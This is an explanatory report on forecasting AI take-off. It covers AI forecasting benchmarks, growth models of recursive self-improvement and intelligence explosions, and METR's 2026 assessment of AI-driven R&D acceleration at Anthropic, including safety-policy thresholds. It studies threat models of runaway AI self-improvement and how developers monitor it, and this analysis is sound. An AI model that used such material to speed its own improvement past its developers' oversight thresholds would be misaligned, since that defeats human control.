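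AI systems seem to have caught up with superforecasters slightly earlier. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

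A test that finds no clear difference between two forecasters doesn't prove that they are equal. The human data are also old. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024, and the AI systems have been tested on entirely different ones. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* emphasises this weakness, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human superforecasters. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's scoring, notes that only 57 market questions determine half of the superforecasters' overall score. FRI plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

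In four quarterly tournaments, Metaculus compared a team of top human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, with a team of the best AI "bots" on the same questions. A negative score means that the bots did worse.

| Quarter | Bots' score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
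| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The Pros won every time, although chance could explain their lead in late 2024. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI systems could overtake the Pros by mid-2027. In May, the Pros were still ahead of individual models on its leaderboard.

AI systems advanced faster in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and AI. In spring 2026, one of Metaculus's own bots, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked 33rd among 1,130 people, and Preseen's system came third. An AI won the summer Cup on 5 September, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares Cup results to exhibitions rather than strict head-to-head tests. The best of many AI entrants is also likely to have been lucky.

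The two sets of results differ partly because they cover different systems. Metaculus gives the models on its leaderboard a standard prompt. The strongest ForecastBench and Cup entries add software that searches for news, breaks the question into parts and combines several forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good software of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model. A team of Pros also pools several people's judgement, which makes it harder to beat than one person. No published comparison shows AI systems beating such a team.

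### From months to years

These tests mostly cover short periods, while take-off forecasts extend years ahead. FRI waits only 50 days before it ranks a new system, and questions in a seasonal Cup resolve within months.

Forecasting skill carries over from weeks to months. According to a 2015 study that Hindustan Times cites, superforecasters could predict which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But an advantage can disappear at longer range. Suppose errors double every month and an AI starts with half a person's error. The AI can then predict one month further ahead than the person, whether the person's limit is two months or ten. Neither would beat historical averages five years ahead. Nobody has measured how fast errors grow in forecasts of world events, but Sotala cites an earlier study by Tetlock in which experts' long-term political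 forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

Long-range forecasts are also slow to check. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI system from the company FutureSearch gives a 7% chance that US respiratory infections will halve by 2040. Nobody can score that forecast for 14 years. The system describes the goal as extremely hard to reach "without transformative AI acceleration", so the right answer depends partly on whether there is a take-off.

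Researchers could get results sooner by testing models on past events, but a model can't reliably ignore what it has already learned. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know the outcomes. A fair test of five-year forecasts would need a model whose training data ended five years ago, and that model would be much weaker than current ones.

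Policymakers often need a conditional forecast, which estimates what would happen if, for example, a government halted large training runs. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the piece thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what the policy would cause. Governments may be more likely to halt training when AI already looks dangerous, so a forecast of trouble after a halt could reflect the danger that prompted the halt.

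## How the strength of feedback sets the speed of take-off

The speed of take-off depends on how strongly better AI speeds up the search for still better AI. A simple growth model shows why even a small error in measuring that strength can spoil a forecast.

### A growth model with one unknown

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of computers can do when running it. The model has two rules:

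A = constant × (cumulative research)^r

research per month = constant × A

The first rule describes how hard improvements are to find. Cumulative research is all the work that humans and AIs have ever done on AI software. The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. The second rule, the feedback loop, assumes that AI does all the research, so software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same computers.

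To double A, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI now works twice as fast, so the time needed changes by a factor of:

next doubling time ÷ last doubling time = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

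Progress can accelerate even though ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed much more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. At r = 1.2, each doubling of software also needs about 1.8 times as much research as the last, but the AI can do twice as much research after each doubling, so the next one takes less time.

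### Why early data barely help

The table compares three values of r when the first doubling takes a time T.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 1.19T | T | 0.89T |
| Fifth doubling | 2.00T | T | 0.63T |
| Tenth doubling | 4.76T | T | 0.35T |
| First two doublings together | 2.19T | 2T | 1.89T |
| First ten doublings together | 24.6T | 10T | 6.3T |

Ten doublings multiply the software level by about a thousand. If the first doubling takes six months, all ten take about three years at r = 1.2 and about twelve years at r = 0.8. Yet the second doubling takes 5.3 months at r = 1.2 and 7.1 months at r = 0.8.

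Measurements of AI progress are often too rough to detect such a gap. If a forecaster's estimate of each doubling time is typically off by 20%, the ratio of two such estimates is typically off by about 28%, which is roughly the difference between the two cases.

Take-off speed is hard to forecast from within the trend mainly because the value of r, which decides whether progress slows or accelerates, has little effect on the first few doublings. By the fifth doubling, the slowing and accelerating cases differ by a factor of three and are easy to tell apart. But at r = 1.2, almost two-thirds of the time needed for a thousandfold improvement has passed by that point.

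Duplicated work makes the problem worse. Economists usually assume that twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress in a month, because some of their work overlaps. They represent this by raising the amount of research at any one time to a power λ, which is at most 1. The dividing line stays at r = 1, but the ratio of successive doubling times becomes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), which is closer to 1. With λ = 0.5, the second doubling takes 0.94T at r = 1.2 and 1.09T at r = 0.8. Ten doublings still take very different times, 7.8T and 15.2T.

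### Estimating r from past progress

Forecasters can estimate r before AI does all the research, because the first rule should also hold when humans do the research. If software doubles every 9 months while cumulative research doubles every 12 months, r is 12 ÷ 9, or about 1.3.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used this approach to ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating on fixed hardware once AI could do all AI research. Most of their evidence came from estimates by Epoch AI:

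| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson considered image recognition the most relevant of these fields. The estimate for image recognition has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both the slowing and the accelerating cases above. Epoch AI had to approximate the amount of research by counting the people who published relevant papers. The estimate also concerns the compute needed to train a model, whereas the feedback loop depends on the compute needed to run one. Eth and Davidson expected the two to fall at similar rates.

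They then adjusted the estimate of r. Improvements made after the main training, such as better tools around a model, might double it. New capabilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. This gave a range of about 1 to 4, which they lowered to about 0.5 to 2 because past progress happened while computing power was growing. They put the probability of a software-driven explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming fixed hardware and no social barriers, but were reluctant to give a number.

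The final range is too wide to settle how fast take-off would be. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take a little over three months at r = 2 and about 85 years at r = 0.5. The adjustments are also matters of judgement, and each is large enough to move the central estimate across the dividing line.

Take-off speed depends on the length of the first doubling as well as on r. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that AI efficiency was doubling about every six months. They guessed that the first doubling after full automation might take only one month, because millions of automated researchers could work at once. In that case, software would improve about thirtyfold within a year even at r = 0.7, where each doubling takes longer than the last. They considered this roughly comparable to current yearly progress from software, hardware and spending combined.

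### Fixed computing power and retraining time

Eth and Davidson examined two obstacles that might prevent an explosion even if the historical value of r is above 1. One is the computing power that experiments need. Past researchers had more computing power each year, so they could run more and larger experiments. Each increase also let them try methods that only work at a larger scale, some of which were probably easy to find. With fixed hardware, those easy discoveries would run out.

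More efficient software partly makes up for this, because it lets the same computers run more experiments. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But if frontier models keep getting larger and only experiments near their size are informative, much of the benefit disappears. Eth and Davidson treat the size of this effect as an open question.

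The other obstacle is the time needed to train each new generation. If every training run takes k times as long as the one before, with k below 1, the total time for any number of runs never exceeds:

first training run ÷ (1 − k)

With a first run of two months and k = 0.9, the limit is 20 months. With k = 0.75, it is 8 months.

Shortening training runs uses up efficiency gains that could otherwise go toward larger models. A developer that makes training thirty times as efficient could, for example, cut the training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. An explosion would need r to stay above 1 even after some of the gains have gone toward shortening runs. Eth and Davidson concluded that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. They cite an estimate by Davidson that retraining would make the transition from full automation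 to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long.

### Growth without a vertical asymptote

At r = 1.2, the doubling times in the simple model never add up to more than 9.2T. The curve therefore rises towards infinity as time approaches 9.2T, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote or a singularity. The model implies that growth would be extremely fast shortly before then, though nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite.

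Ord shows that this prediction depends on treating the feedback as continuous. In the simple model, every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. A real loop needs a certain generation time to go round. Ord proved that a loop with separate rounds has a vertical asymptote only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total even over infinitely many rounds.
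- The improvements add up to an unlimited total.

If the first round of self-improvement takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. But if the rounds shorten more slowly, with the second taking half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote.

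If the generation time shrinks fast enough, even a constant improvement in each round produces an asymptote. If it doesn't, larger improvements can't produce one, because only a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount, happen before any given date.

Suppose that r = 1.2, every generation takes the same time, and the first generation of AI does as much research as people had done before it. In the continuous model, software improvement goes to infinity after five generation times. If each generation has to wait for the previous one to finish, software has improved only about 180-fold by then. Growth is still faster than exponential, because software improves 2.3-fold in the first generation and 3.6-fold in the fifth.

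Ord also found continuous equations with this kind of growth. Economists often write the rate of improvement as A raised to some power (2 − 1/r in the simple model). Any power above 1 gives an asymptote. If the rate is instead proportional to A × log(A), growth is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the research community grew.

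An accelerating trend is therefore not evidence of an approaching asymptote. If a measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, the measure would still be finite at every later date.

Ord thinks that generation times probably have a lower limit. The fastest loops, such as changes to the software around a model, can take seconds but improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements unless the slower parts changed too. He considers the following course plausible:

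1. AI improves exponentially at the speed of human research.
2. Automation shortens the generation time, so the growth rate rises.
3. The generation time reaches its lower limit, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. Improvements run out and progress levels off.

This would not necessarily be safe. Even if automation made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, a decade of progress would happen every year.

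Ord's analysis also limits what a forecaster can conclude from r. Whether a curve has an asymptote depends on its entire future course, because much faster growth can follow a period of slow growth. A measured r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but it can't confirm one unless the forecaster assumes the same equation will keep holding. Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times.

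### When a crossed threshold becomes visible

A loop may already be strong enough to sustain acceleration while progress still looks ordinary. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, analyses this with a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

reproduction number = χ × a ÷ σ

- a is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research.
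- χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system.
- σ is how quickly further progress gets harder as capability rises.

The effect of a small improvement grows over successive rounds if the reproduction number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. In the simple growth model, where the whole benefit gets through at once, this number equals r. In Burtsev's version, it can change as AI improves. For example, it can rise when a company removes a bottleneck in testing, even if the models are no more capable.

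The delay before an improvement helps research, τ, doesn't affect where the threshold lies, but it does affect how soon anyone can see that the loop has crossed it. However fast research is, the extra growth can't exceed a rate of:

ln(reproduction number) ÷ τ

With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, an improvement's effect takes at least 1.9 years to double. Doubling takes much longer when research is slow. If rising difficulty lowers research productivity by 10% a year, Burtsev's equation gives a doubling time of about 37 years for the same reproduction number. Over a few years, growth that slow would be indistinguishable from ordinary progress.

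Rapid growth can also occur below the threshold. More staff or computing power makes research faster, but in Burtsev's basic model it speeds up the feedback and the rise in difficulty equally, so the reproduction number stays the same. Forecasters therefore can't tell from the speed of progress alone whether the loop has crossed the threshold. They would have to measure how much each generation of AI improves research on the next.

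Burtsev compares several scenarios that differ only in the strength of feedback, a. The delay is six months in all of them. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point halfway between today's AI and the limit of the current research approach, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as the point 80% of the way to that limit. In the scenario without feedback, AGI arrives in 24 years.

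| Strength of feedback, a | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Nobody has measured a, and Burtsev chose the other values for illustration, so these results are not forecasts. But they show that the strength of feedback can affect how long take-off lasts much more than when it starts. Increasing a from 3 to 6 cuts the time to AGI by about a third and the time from AGI to ASI by more than three-quarters.

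At a = 0.5, the loop never crosses the threshold, but ASI still arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. At a = 3, the loop rises above the threshold for a while but falls back below it well before AGI, so an observer who looked for self-sustaining acceleration only after AGI would miss it.

Measurements inside one company could also miss the threshold. Burtsev shows that several laboratories can cross it together when none would alone, because each uses the others' improvements. A forecaster would need to know how quickly ideas and tools spread between companies as well as how strong each company's feedback loop is.

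### Why the models disagree

All these models compare the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research, and Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a similar threshold. The models differ mainly in what happens once the feedback is strong enough.

The disagreement about asymptotes comes from whether progress is modelled as a continuous curve or as a series of generations. The choice matters little while doublings take much longer than a generation. If software doubles every two years and a new generation takes three months, a continuous curve is a reasonable approximation. If doublings shrink to a week while a generation still takes three months, the curve includes research by AI systems that don't exist yet.

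The models also differ over how many researchers can usefully work at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that standard models allow any speed of progress given enough researchers. He finds this implausible, arguing that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, build and test improvements in sequence.

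Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully happen in parallel. Better technology raises the ceiling, for example through simulators that allow simultaneous tests or better ways to coordinate AI agents. If r is above 1, three outcomes are possible:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the amount of available research, the standard forecast holds.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
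- If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation increases the growth rate without causing continuing acceleration.

In Trammell's model, an r of at least 1 is still necessary for an explosion on fixed inputs, but it is no longer sufficient. Researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring when additional agents stop helping. Automated researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and experiment records immediately, and this could raise the ceiling a great deal without removing it.

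Treating software as a single level A can also hide a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* replaces r with separate returns for efficiency and capability, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do eventually limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks without doing more research on each.

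It estimates from recent data that returns are 3.45 for capability (95% interval: 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of its simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, so better measurements could change the forecast considerably.

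The 49% figure is an incomplete estimate of the chance of an explosion. The model covers only the computing power that runs automated researchers, and omits shortages of computing power for training and experiments. It also assumes that returns stay constant as AI improves, so it has a vertical asymptote whenever both returns are above 1.

### Limits that end the acceleration

No real system can keep r above 1 forever. A fixed stock of computers can run only a finite number of different programs, and signals take time to travel through the hardware. As software approached the best those computers could run, r would fall to zero.

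Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Eth and Davidson argue that it is probably well above the level of the first AI that can automate research. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations by the time a person has grown up and learned to work. Developers in 2025 were using close to 10^26 to train their largest models. If the estimate is right, much more efficient learning is possible. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and knowing that an efficient method exists doesn't tell us how hard it is to find.

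Progress may also stop well before any ultimate limit. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's case against an explosion, AI depends on many components, such as search, computation and storage, and any one that is hard to improve could hold back the rest. Ord adds that the available training data may lack the information needed for some skills, and that even the best possible neural network may be far worse than another kind of AI running on the same computers.

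Such a limit could be temporary. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as AI nears the limit of the current approach, and the reproduction number falls below 1. A new approach could move the limit and raise the number again, so progress could accelerate in several bursts with slower periods between them.

The limit mainly determines how long acceleration lasts, and it is hard to estimate from early data. If r stayed at 1.2 for ten doublings, software would improve a thousandfold and the last doubling would take about a third as long as the first. If r instead fell sharply after two doublings, progress would soon slow down, but those first two doublings would look the same.

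## Measuring the feedback in AI research today

Growth models of take-off require an estimate of how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. AI companies hold most of the evidence about this. In 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of its evidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had roughly 2.5 full-time-equivalent staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building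 AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR relied mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that AECI scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

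| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same question under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects only one method of analysis. The lowest estimates from other methods show hardly any acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its scores could be the better guide.

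The estimate also depends on which models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Three of these finished training between July and October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models change the shape of the trend as well as its slope. They make it hard to maintain that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, and otherwise continued at the same rate, which is a possible reading of the public models alone. One good discovery could cause a single jump, whereas a feedback loop should keep progress fast, so outside forecasters who have only the public scores lack the data that best distinguish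 the two.

Simply releasing models more often can make a developer appear to be progressing faster if a chart holds the record flat until the next release. In its own tests for acceleration across the industry, Epoch AI selected and spaced the data in four ways and fitted eight kinds of curve to each version. One of the four ways instead draws a straight line between record-setting models.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

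METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the reasoning as a process of elimination: a burst of hiring, a new supply of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but none of them explains why it has lasted.

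The 80% applies to the increase in speed, so AI's effect is smaller than the headline figure. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI's added help would be running at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7. AI multiplies it by about 1.2 if the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one, and by about 2.1 if the pace is three times the old one. These figures exclude the help AI was already giving before October 2025, which is part of the old rate.

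Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes that the removals included "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the main conclusions. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and describe the kinds of evidence involved. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain about them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, also reports some disagreement within METR's team.

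Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information could accelerate other developers. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would give rivals "a roadmap". In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He also promises a report from Anthropic "in the coming weeks" with its own analysis of how fast it is progressing.

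The estimate matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. 80,000 Hours describes it as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version of the August report "overall understates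 the level of acceleration". METR's central estimates for October imply that AI's own contribution is a factor of 1.7 rather than 2, so whether Anthropic has crossed such a threshold may depend on exactly how it measures acceleration.

### Causes that rise together

If a company triples its staff, computing power and use of AI in the same year and its progress doubles, any of the three could explain the whole gain. A change of research direction could also explain it, because a new training method often brings a run of easy improvements no matter who does the work. Because these causes change together, the data can't show how much each one contributes, which economists call an identification problem.

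The AI industry is close to this situation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the number of staff at leading AI companies grows two- to threefold a year, the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, and the compute used to train a model four- to fivefold.

METR's argument about compute avoids part of the problem because it concerns changes in growth. Training compute was growing quickly before October 2025 and did not start growing faster, so it can't easily explain why progress sped up. The other causes then have to account for the whole increase. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If compute also grows 4.5-fold, the combined effect is to multiply effective compute by about 13.5 each year. Capability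 scores rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling their pace requires a yearly factor of 13.5², or about 180. With compute still growing 4.5-fold, algorithms would have to contribute a factor of about 40 a year instead of 3.

These are rough figures for the whole industry, and Anthropic's may be quite different. But the implied jump is large enough that some of the rise in scores may have come from training on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Infobae reports that METR says its estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration.

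Experiments would resolve more uncertainty than trends can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Using AI agents as the labour would make this cheaper. It would be cheaper still for a company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

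### From capability to research labour

Tom Davidson, Eth's co-author, divides the feedback loop into three stages:

- Capability to labour: how much more research work people and AI do together when the AI improves.
- Labour to total effort: how much that work adds to research as a whole, which also needs compute for experiments.
- Effort to capability: how much the extra research improves the next model.

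METR's estimate of the overall pace reflects all three steps, along with everything else that changed at Anthropic. Most figures that companies publish cover only the step from capability to labour.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each merged eight times as much code a day as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware lists two more company figures. Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. In a recurring test of how much each model can speed up training code, the speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic measured all these figures itself, and nobody has audited them.

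There is also some evidence about research taste. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude and human researchers made decisions about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that even if coding is only part of the job, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. A simple calculation makes this more plausible than it sounds. If 1% more code produces a third of a percent more research, then eight times the code produces 8^(1/3) = 2 times the research. But Kwa's conclusion depends on each line being as useful as a line written before 2025, and AI may well write longer code, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Others at METR disagree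 with him.

Anthropic staff give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. The figure was half that a few months earlier, with Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same amount.

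METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in May, when it criticised the small sample, coarse questions and framing of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It also noted that earlier research had found such answers hard to calibrate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Redwood argues that, for the claim to be true, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one in which nobody had AI but every technical employee did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. It considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

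Controlled experiments don't rely on people's impressions, but METR (2026) reports that the spread of AI has made them harder to run. A 2025 trial by METR researchers found that AI made experienced open-source programmers slower. For a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR recruited ten of the same programmers and 47 new ones, paid them $50 an hour, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task they had listed in advance. Programmers who depend on AI have reason to avoid a study that may take it away, or to withhold the tasks on which it helps most. The trial would then understate the gain from AI, which is the opposite of the bias in the staff polls.

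### From labour to total effort

Even a very large increase in research labour might add little to total research effort if labour can't replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, a company can make up for scarce compute with more labour. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. The table shows total research effort, relative to the starting level, when labour grows and compute stays fixed. It uses a standard formula that gives labour and compute equal weight, so the numbers are only illustrative.

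| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If σ is 0.5, an infinite number of automated researchers would only double research effort, but if σ is 2, a hundred times the labour would multiply it by thirty. So a forecaster who doesn't know σ can't say whether a 12-fold gain in individual productivity would speed up a company's research a lot or hardly at all.

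Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). They used differences in the relative prices of labour and compute. If companies switch readily to whichever input becomes cheaper, the two are good substitutes. Their answer depended on what counts as an experiment. When they counted compute in the ordinary way, labour replaced it easily. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, labour and compute became strong complements, meaning that neither was much use without the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

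Both assumptions are partly true. An engineer can test a faster data loader on a small model, while a change that helps only at large scale takes a lot of compute to test. σ therefore depends on a company's mix of research, and it could fall as automated researchers use up the ideas that need little compute to test.

METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is weak evidence about σ, since Anthropic's compute was also growing. METR also said its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and that it had little confidence in the conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

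### Is the loop self-sustaining?

Tom Cunningham, who also works at METR, and his colleagues combined the stages in a single calculation, which they published on 15 September 2026, while METR was still working inside Anthropic. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs.

Their model measures each link in the loop by an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. When effects pass through several links in turn, their elasticities multiply, so a single weak link can hold back the whole loop. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

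return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The middle term combines Davidson's steps from capability to labour and from labour to total effort. The two outer terms cover the step from effort to capability. Cunningham and colleagues fill them in as follows:

- Return to research: 1. This is the r of the growth models. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year.
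- Response of capability to algorithms: 6.5. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. They assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency does as much.

The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

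To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Staff later reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Multiplying the three terms gives roughly 0.56, well short of 1. The true figure for this period should be lower still, because the fourfold claim is probably too high and total research effort rises by less than staff productivity does. However, 9% is an average, and the gain per point has been rising.

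The conclusion depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates, one of which has efficiency growing tenfold a year across all of training, rather than threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. The loop would then count as self-sustaining if staff really were four times as productive, but not if they were only twice as productive, which gives about 4% a point.

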